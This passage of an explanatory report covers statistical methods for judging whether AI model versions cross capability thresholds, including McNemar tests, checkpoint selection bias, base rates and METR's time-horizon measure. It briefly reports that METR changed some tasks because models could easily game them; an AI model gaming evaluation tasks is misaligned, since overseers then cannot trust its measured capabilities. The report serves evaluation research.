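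Shang and colleagues simulated 500 people taking a 20-item test of three skills, then fitted a two-state model and a partial-mastery model to the results. When mastery was all-or-nothing, both models misclassified about 4% to 7% of skills. When mastery was partial, and a score above 0.5 counted as having the skill, the two-state model misclassified 22% to 29% and the partial-mastery model 18% to 28%. Allowing for partial mastery therefore adds little error when there is none, but wrongly assuming two states can add several percentage points. Even the correct model made far more mistakes when mastery was partial, because many simulated people were close to the 0.5 cutoff.

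One suggested way to check whether mastery is all-or-nothing is to plot the estimated mastery scores and see whether they pile up near 0 and 1. Another is to stretch the range from 0 to 1 onto an infinite scale and look at the variance of the scores, which is large when mastery is all-or-nothing. On a real test of subtracting fractions, taken by 536 pupils, the variance was between 10 and 69 for five of the eight skills, such as finding a common denominator, and between 2.5 and 3.5 for the other three, such as reducing an answer to its simplest form. A single test can therefore include both all-or-nothing skills and skills that pupils master by degrees.

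*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated graded mastery of skills for 3,811 language models from their results on 9,523 items in five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills that each item requires, and a program merged similar descriptions into 100 skills. A neural network then gave each evaluated model a mastery score between 0 and 1 on each skill. When the researchers retrained the network from new random starting points, the models' scores on each skill correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. A rival method whose dimensions have no fixed meaning reached at most 0.43, even after the researchers rotated its results into the best alignment.

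This shows that the fitting is repeatable, which is necessary for setting a cutoff on a mastery score. It doesn't show that the skills are the right ones, because every run used the same skill labels. Three human annotators checked 780 skill-question pairs, and in 84% of them a majority agreed that the question required the skill. The study also provides little evidence about whether the skills really come in degrees, since Arda and colleagues built a scale from 0 to 1 into the method.

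### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

Whether the two-state model is realistic depends partly on a dispute about "emergent" capabilities, which larger language models seem to gain abruptly. Some researchers think a model can learn certain skills only once it reaches a particular size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued instead that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by how researchers score the answers.

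Suppose a model gets credit only if it completes ten steps without a mistake. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. The score jumps although the underlying skill improves steadily, and a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives each correct word, would not show a jump. A large difference between two versions' scores is therefore weak evidence that a capability is either present or absent. But this doesn't explain every jump. By Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, 8% of the datasets with the most abrupt improvements in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still showed sudden gains.

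In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether chance in training could explain emergent capabilities. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 200 of each size to add long numbers and 250 of each size to count, varying only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits.

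At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that could handle the longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump with one seed and steady improvement with another. The share of successful models mostly changed smoothly with size. The jumps between one model and the next were real, but they didn't all happen at the same size. The two clusters appeared abruptly once models had some minimum capacity, often at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded.

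The researchers also used a continuous measure to check whether exact scoring had created the clusters. It was based on loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the right answer. They took the highest loss on any part of each answer and averaged these values over the test. The addition models still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the failing models were more spread out, so the division was less clear.

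They then tested a setup closer to real language models. They erased the final attention layer and the output layer of models from the open Qwen2.5 family, then retrained them on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The main text gives 80 runs for each setting, although the appendix gives 20 for one set of runs with the larger model. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the small models (0.5 billion parameters) scored close to zero. At 10%, the small models' scores split into two clusters, and above 20% they were all around or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models (1.5 billion parameters) all reached that level at 10%. The small models' two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

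The Qwen result has limited relevance to dangerous capabilities. The lower cluster consists of models that failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and many models in the upper cluster still scored close to chance. The division is therefore mainly between models that had learned the format and models that hadn't, so it provides little evidence on whether knowledge of chemistry, for example, is simply present or absent.

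In an experiment on English grammar, small models learned to turn statements into questions, and the test distinguished the correct rule from a simpler, wrong one. Three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore describe a group of models that each score about 70%, or a group in which 70% of the models have fully learned the rule and the rest haven't learned it at all.

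All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the Qwen models were partly erased before retraining. More importantly, the clusters consist of repeated training runs that differ only by chance. Successive released versions usually also differ in their data, size and training methods, which could put some versions between the clusters. The study makes a two-state model plausible for some narrow skills, but it doesn't justify assuming two states for versions A, B and C.

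The counting results do support the earlier advice to allow for some chance that a new version loses a capability. Over a range of sizes, wider models scored lower on average because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A developer that trained a single larger model could have ended up with one that lacked a skill its predecessor had.

### How much depends on the exact mark

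If scores form clusters with a wide gap between them, any pass mark in the gap gives almost the same verdicts. *Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with a benchmark in which AI agents work out which planets orbit a star from small changes in the star's motion. Each answer gets a match score for how closely its planets agree with the true ones. To pass, it must score at least 0.80 and meet three other conditions.

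Most answers scored above 0.9 or below 0.5, and only 17% fell between 0.70 and 0.90. Raising or lowering the pass mark by 10%, to 0.88 or 0.72, changed the agents' overall pass rates by at most 5 points. The effect was larger on medium-difficulty tasks, where lowering the mark to 0.72 raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 30% to 39%. On the hardest tasks, raising the mark to 0.88 reduced most agents' pass rates to zero, though none had been above 6%.

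Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, found a much stronger effect. Their 77 tasks ask agents for everyday work, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A language model grades several parts of the result, and a task counts as passed if the weighted average is at least 85% and no part is clearly deficient. Recalculating 1,463 runs with other marks gave these pass rates:

| Mark for each task | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
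|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 79.2% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 49.4% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 29.9% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Nearly half of all runs pass with a mark of 75% but fail with a mark of 95%. Around the official mark, about 2.5% of the runs stop passing with each additional point. Suppose a developer counted a capability as present if a model passed at least half of the tasks. Both models in the table would have the capability with a mark of 80% for each task, and neither would with a mark of 90%. At 85%, Claude Opus 5.5 would have it and GPT-6.1 Sol would fall one task short.

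The ranking of agents is much more stable. With pass marks from 75% to 90%, it correlates at 0.94 or higher with the ranking at the official mark of 85%. That is stable enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a developer defend a verdict that depends on the choice of that mark.

The different results make sense given what the benchmarks measure. An agent usually either finds the right planet or settles on a wrong one, whereas a travel plan can be good in some parts and weak in others, so its average often ends up in the middle. In both benchmarks, however, the pass mark applies to a single task. Clear passes and fails on each task make the grading robust, but they don't divide the agents into two groups. In *Stargazer*, the eight agents' pass rates on easy tasks ranged from 13% to 80%, and a pass mark for the whole test could easily fall close to one of these rates.

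### Choosing between the models

If an evaluator has scores from many models or training runs, a dip test can show whether the scores form more than one cluster. Zhao and colleagues used this test on the Qwen models. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between the two. Three versions are far too few for a dip test, and even with many scores, noise can merge two real groups. On a 100-item test with true success rates near 80%, two equally common groups produce separate peaks only if their rates are more than about 8 points apart. For example, groups at 70% and 85% would be visible, but groups at 78% and 82% would look like one.

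Two peaks in the distribution of scores don't prove that a capability is either present or absent. A sample of very small and very large models may have two peaks only because it leaves out medium-sized ones.

Another check is to fit both kinds of model to some of the results and see which predicts the rest better. Shang and colleagues compared the models on the fraction test, and partial mastery did clearly better on criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. The comparison can depend on which results the evaluator holds back. Arda and colleagues measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. When every item had appeared in training with some other models, ordinary IRT with one ability per model reached 86.2% and the method with 100 skills reached 81.7%. On new items, the skill-based method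 reached 72.2%, while IRT could make no predictions because it had no estimates of their difficulty.

Models that predict well on average may still leave it unclear whether a particular version has the capability. The two-state model gives version B an 80% chance of success on its next item, and the graded model gives it 78%. It would take a great many single answers to tell these predictions apart, yet the probability that B has the capability is 0.69 under the first model and 0.36 under the second. A longer test is more informative if the evaluator checks whether the total score fits either state. On 100 items, B's score of 79 is 1.7 standard deviations below the two-state model's expected score with the capability and 2.0 above its expected score without it, so either state is possible. A score of 790 out of 1,000 would be more than five standard deviations from both expected scores, and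 the evaluator should then reject the two-state model, however certain its verdict.

The evaluator can also calculate the verdict under both the two-state model and the graded model. With the penalties used earlier, the verdict is "absent" below 10% and "present" above 50%. Under both models, version A is undecided and version C has the capability. Version B has it under the two-state model but is undecided under the graded one. Unless there is independent evidence for two states, "undecided" is the safer verdict for B, because "present" depends on an assumption that 100 items can't test.

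## How can a real change between two versions be told from noise?

On the 100-item test, version B scored 79 and failed, and version C scored 83 and passed. The change in verdict could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of exactly 80% and each faced fresh items, the earlier version would fail and the later one would pass about a quarter of the time. To find out whether C improved on B, an evaluator should ignore the pass mark and compare the two versions item by item.

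### Comparing versions on the same items

Suppose B and C took the same 100 items, with these results:

| | C right | C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 75 | 4 |
| B wrong | 8 | 13 |

C gained 8 items and lost 4. If $g$ is the number of gains, $l$ the number of losses and $n$ the number of items, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

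This gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so the 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from −2.7 to 10.7. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of items would give a standard error of 5.5 points. That is too high, because an unusually easy or hard set of items affects both versions in much the same way, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. Miller calls pairing a "free" gain in precision because it needs no extra testing. If C kept gaining 8 items and losing 4 in every hundred, the interval would exclude zero after about 285 items, compared with about 740 without pairing.

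The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. It counts only the 12 items that flipped and leaves out the 88 on which B and C agree. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 is then 0.39, so these results are weak evidence that C is better.

No net gain of four items could reach the usual 5% level in this test, since even four gains and no losses give a p-value of 0.125. The more items flip, the larger the net gain has to be:

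| Items that flip | Most even split with p < 0.05 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 14 |

Real models often produce close results too. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests whether agents can identify something, look up its properties and calculate with them. On its 268 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. With a pass mark of 19%, Claude would have passed and Gemini failed, but the difference between their scores was not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.24).

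Results can flip between right and wrong even when nothing about a model has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small Llama model twice on 25,282 items at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the results flipped. They then tried several ways of making the model more efficient. Storing part of its working memory at lower precision flipped 9.0% of results and lowered the score by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 1 in 60,000. Another method flipped 8.7% but left the score practically unchanged. Evaluators can therefore judge whether a model got worse by checking whether more results flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but not by counting all the flips.

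Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing items that are unlikely to flip, because running them takes compute but adds almost no information about the difference. This nearly halved one large test while keeping 86% of the flips caused by a heavier form of compression. An evaluator who also needs to know whether the model passes can't remove these items, because the score on the remaining ones would no longer be comparable with the pass mark.

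### When reruns help

Rerunning two versions on the same items can reduce the error in the difference between their scores much more than the error in either score. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which always gets 60% of items right and has an even chance on the rest, is followed by a version with the same chances on every item. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points. With ten runs each, it falls to 1.4 points, while the standard error of each version's own score is still 2.6 points.

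Wang found a similar pattern across more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per item, the standard error of a difference was usually about the same as that of a single score, and luck typically contributed more to it than the choice of items. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
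|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

### When a real change goes unnoticed

A p-value of 0.39 doesn't mean that B and C are equally good, because the interval also allows an improvement of 10 points. How often a comparison detects a real drop depends on the size of the drop $\delta$, the share $f$ of items that flip, and the number of items. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues give the chance of detection as

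$$1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \delta\sqrt{n/f}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 10% of items flip, a 100-item test has only a 24% chance of detecting a drop of 3 points. It would take about 690 items to raise that to 80%.

Two incidents at Anthropic show how tests can miss a real change. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), software bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September 2025. The company's tests didn't capture what users were reporting, and it concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". In April 2026, after weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, Anthropic instructed its coding product to keep replies short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.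 One drop among many tests could be luck, but this one appeared in both models that Anthropic checked.

### Gains and losses within the total

A net gain of four items could come from slight improvement on every item, or from large gains on some items and large losses on others. Cacioli (2026) distinguished between these cases in *Beyond the Mean* with the Reliable Change Index (RCI), which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli treated each test item as a patient and repeated answers to that item as repeated assessments.

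Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each answered the same 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, ten times at a temperature of 0.7. If $p_{i,\text{old}}$ and $p_{i,\text{new}}$ are the shares of right answers to item $i$, the index is

$$\text{RCI}_i = \frac{p_{i,\text{new}} - p_{i,\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}}, \qquad \text{SEM} = \text{SD}\sqrt{1-r}$$

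SD is the standard deviation of the model's success rates across items. The reliability $r$ measures how well success rates from one half of the answers agree with those from the other half. An item counts as reliably changed if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With the published errors, a difference of two right answers out of ten was enough to count as a reliable change in both pairs.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
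|---|---|---|
| Net change in score | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Items reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Items reliably changed | 21.3% | 28.0% |

The last row shows the churn, the share of items that changed in either direction. Among these items, the median shift was five answers out of ten for the Llama pair and nine out of ten for the Qwen pair. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 got worse at law.

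Cacioli then checked how many of these changes a single answer per item would have revealed for the Llama pair. Comparing one answer from each version, both at temperature zero, missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed items (42%). It flagged 329 items as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. The paper's summary describes the 25% as a share of all unchanged items, but the 83 items are only about 5% of that group.

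The exact amount of churn is less certain than the table suggests. For the Llama pair, the paper gives the number of changed items as 426 in some places and 591 (30% of the test) in others. More than half of the items (52% for Llama and 67% for Qwen) were at the floor or ceiling, meaning each version got them either always right or always wrong. Cacioli left these out of the detailed analysis, so the finding of widespread change applies only to the remaining items. The study also covers only two pairs of small models.

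The most serious problem is that the index uses one error size for every item. Repeated answers hardly vary on the many items at the floor or ceiling, so the average error is too small for items in the middle. If both versions have an even chance of answering an item correctly, their results out of ten will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index will wrongly count this as a change. Cacioli considers the method conservative because using separate errors for different levels of difficulty found even more changes, but the binomial distribution shows that it is too lenient for items in the middle. The largest shifts are safer evidence of a real change, because an unchanged item would almost never shift by nine answers out of ten.

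Cacioli's permutation check was meant to show how much change chance could produce. It swapped the version labels at random 1,000 times and recorded the 95th percentile of the counts. For Qwen, the 306 gains exceeded this limit of 299 and the 254 losses did not, but that doesn't show the losses were noise. The limit is what one would expect from swapping all ten answers to an item together, which keeps the size of each change and randomises only its direction. With 560 changed items, such swaps produce about 280 losses on average and rarely more than 299. Gains and losses could never both exceed the limit, because they total only 560. The check therefore tests whether gains outnumber losses, much as McNemar's test does.

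Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, give stronger evidence from much more capable models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. An item counted as changed only if the difference was statistically significant, after a correction for testing many items, and the success rate had moved by at least 20 points. When they shuffled the individual answers between versions, the procedure found essentially no changes, but in the real data it found changes in 12% to 24% of items. These are some of the results:

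| Upgrade | Test | Net change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad maths | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |

Xu and Wu chose these tests because many of the items were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and they rejected MMLU-Pro because it had too few such items. Churn on a typical test may therefore be lower.

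Other studies count negative flips, which are items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. C has four, or 5% of the items B got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that negative flips are not simply the items that were hardest for the old version. The negative flip rate also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which uses language models to grade search results, reports a rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another for an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5.

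On multiple-choice tests, some flips come from guessing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many by assuming that a guess is equally likely to be any option. With four options, B's 21% wrong answers would imply that another 7% were right by luck. C gets 17% of items wrong, so about $0.07 \times 0.17 = 1.2\%$ of items would flip from right to wrong by chance, or roughly one of C's four losses.

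### High scores tend to fall

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A high score is more likely to have been helped by luck than hurt by it, and that luck doesn't carry over to a new set of items.

Suppose the true success rates of comparable versions average $\mu = 78\%$ with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3 points, and the test has a standard error of 4 points. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a version's true success rate is

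$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}\,(\text{score} - \mu)$$

The fraction is 9/25, or 0.36, so C's score of 83 gives an estimate of 79.8%, just below the pass mark. B's estimate is 78.4%, so the gap between the versions shrinks from 4 points to 1.4. These numbers depend on the assumed average and spread, but any reasonable choice moves a high score towards the average.

The same effect explains part of the pattern in Cacioli's results. Of the items that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 got reliably better and none got worse, while of those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none got better. Items near 0% or 100% also have little room to move closer to that limit. Neither effect readily explains why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law.

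### The best of several checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of a model called checkpoints. If they test several and report the highest score, they are also selecting for luck. Suppose all the checkpoints have a true success rate of 75%, so that each has a 15% chance of scoring 80 or more. The chance that at least one reaches the mark is then:

| Checkpoints tested | Fresh items for each | Same 100 items for all |
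|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 62% |
| 20 | 96% | 77% |

The last column assumes that every checkpoint always answers half of the item pool correctly and has an even chance on each of the other items. Giving every checkpoint the same items reduces the risk, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. Even then, a developer who tries ten equally capable checkpoints will probably find one that passes.

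Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the best-scoring checkpoint's advantage over the final one is real. For 75 training runs, most with 10 or 11 checkpoints, they split the test items in half and picked the checkpoint that scored best on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 points on that half, but by 0.05 points on the other (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34).

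The drop can be much larger when the first test is small. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of problems in training language models, the best checkpoints scored 7 to 11 points lower on a 500-question test than on a 36-question one. At a score of 60%, the standard error on 36 questions is about 8 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a simulation study of randomised experiments, also finds that the bias from picking a winner is largest when samples are small and the candidates nearly tie.

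Developers can also select versions on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

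The remedy is to choose a checkpoint using one set of items, then test it once on items that were not used to choose it. If that is too expensive, the developer should at least publish how many checkpoints it tried. For dangerous capabilities, acting on the highest score errs on the side of caution, because it mainly produces false passes. Choosing the checkpoint that scored lowest on the danger test would be worse, because a capable model could then look safe by chance.

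### What a comparison adds near the mark

A comparison can show that a new version improved even when neither version has a clear verdict. Suppose C had gained 10 items and lost 2, for a score of 87. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.04, which is fairly good evidence of improvement over B. But 80% would be inside the 95% Wilson intervals for both versions, so both would remain undecided. The developer would learn that ability is rising and that it should prepare for a later version to pass, but not whether C has already reached the capability threshold.

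A version's abilities can also change without changing its score. If it gained ten items on programming and lost ten on chemistry, it would still score 79. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should therefore group the items by skill before seeing the results and compare the versions within each group. But the evaluator can detect only large changes in small groups. With four groups of 25 items and a 5% risk of any false alarm across all four, a version with no gains in a group would need at least eight losses there to count as reliably worse.

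Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss steady progress. If ten releases in a row each improved by one point, a 100-item test would rarely show a significant difference between consecutive releases, even though the total gain would be 10 points. It is safer to compare each new version with the last fully evaluated one, using the same items and settings for both.

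## Does the same pass mark mean the same thing for a new version?

Testing two versions on the same items with the same settings makes their scores comparable. But 80 may no longer be the right pass mark, because the developer chose it with earlier models in mind. As models improve, a pass mark can stop matching the capability threshold it is meant to represent, even if the test stays the same. Tests also change when people replace broken tasks or upgrade the model that grades the answers.

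### When more versions have the capability

Suppose a test passes 85% of the versions that have a capability (its sensitivity) and fails 85% of those that lack it (its specificity). How far to trust a verdict also depends on the base rate, the share of versions that have the capability. If 50 versions out of 1,000 have it, the test passes about 43 of them, but it also passes about 143 of the other 950. Only 23% of passes are then correct, while 99% of fails are. The picture changes as capable versions become more common:

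| Versions with the capability | Passes that are correct | Fails that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 96% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 80% | 96% | 59% |
| 90% | 98% | 39% |

Medical statisticians call these percentages predictive values. They change with the base rate even when the test's accuracy doesn't. At a base rate of 5%, about one in 110 versions that fail is actually capable. At 50%, it is about one in seven. A developer that relied on fail results while capable models were rare could easily go on relying on them for too long.

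The developer would have to lower the mark to keep the same level of confidence. Raising the base rate from 5% to 50% multiplies the prior odds by 19. In the two-state model with success rates of 85% and 70%, each additional right answer multiplies the odds by 2.4, so the change in the base rate has the same effect as a little over three more right answers.

The sensitivity and specificity can change too, because they are averages over whichever versions the developer tests. On the 100-item test, a version with a true success rate of 85% passes 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 70% passes 2% of the time. If half the versions are at each rate, 98% of passes and 93% of fails are correct. If half are at 82% and half at 78%, those figures drop to 67% and 72%. When models improve gradually past the pass mark, the test will therefore classify them less accurately than its record on older,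 more varied models suggests.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a broad knowledge test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is around 93%. Even a model that knew everything would fall short of a 95% pass mark, and a model that reached it would probably have memorised some wrong answers.

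Scores near the top measure a model's ability less precisely than their small standard errors suggest. With 100 items of equal difficulty, the standard error of the score falls from 4 points at a true success rate of 80% to 1 point at 99%. On the scale of the model's ability, the error rises from 0.25 to 1.0, because one more right answer near the top could reflect a small improvement or a very large one.

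### METR's time horizon

The best-documented case of saturation is a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. It rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

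METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is close to the one for item response theory, except that the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty and the slope varies by model instead of by item. When a task's length equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

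A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail some two-hour tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws new sets of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original study's main authors said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Under the interval rule, Opus 4.5 would have been classified as undecided at any pass mark from two to twenty hours.

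### The same models on a new set of tasks

The interval's upper end was so high because only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or models could easily game the task. The new suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them and estimates the rest.

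For Opus 4.5, the revision cut the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. (METR's comparison uses a slightly higher upper end for the old interval, 21 hours 8 minutes.) But it also moved the estimates themselves. In minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets, some of them were:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
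| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

With a pass mark of three hours, GPT-5 would have failed on the old suite and passed on the new one without any change to the model. The interval rule would have prevented this reversal, since both of GPT-5's intervals include three hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Because horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

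When METR introduced the new task suite, it also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old software, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software. The other three models showed no significant difference. METR also ran three models on the new suite with both sets of software, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two.

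### Outgrowing the new suite

The extra tasks helped METR only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". That month METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6, and by April the result's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

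The fitted curve helps explain this. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of about 70 minutes imply a $\beta$ of roughly 0.6. With those values, it would still complete a 30-hour task 37% of the time, so even the suite's longest tasks are not reliably too hard for it. The upper half of the curve's range is based on very few results.

With so little data to hold the curve in place, the method of analysis matters more. METR found in March 2026 that its calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made them all slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon under several other assumptions:

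| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

All of these are inside the published interval, but with a pass mark of eight hours, the first two rows would pass and the other three would fail.

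Strangely, giving the model extra successes on very short tasks lowers its horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to be shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A new version that improved only on the easiest tasks could therefore drop below a pass mark that its predecessor had cleared, which couldn't happen if the score were a count of correct answers.

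Errors in task lengths matter because they can be large. METR expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be overestimates, because of the same regression to the mean that affects high scores. METR's adjustment is very uncertain because it adds more noise to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise.

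Other corrections lengthen the horizon. METR averages only the successful human attempts, leaving out people who gave up or ran out of time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included those failed attempts and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but it moves every model relative to a fixed pass mark.

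Hours also mislead evaluators about how far a model is from a pass mark. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that benchmarks can usually rank models, but that equal steps in score need not be equal steps in capability. A model that is 90% of the way to a pass mark in hours may still have most of the difficulty ahead of it.

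Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. It added the warning with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. So METR has responded to saturation partly by measuring different things, which makes it harder to keep using an old pass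 mark.

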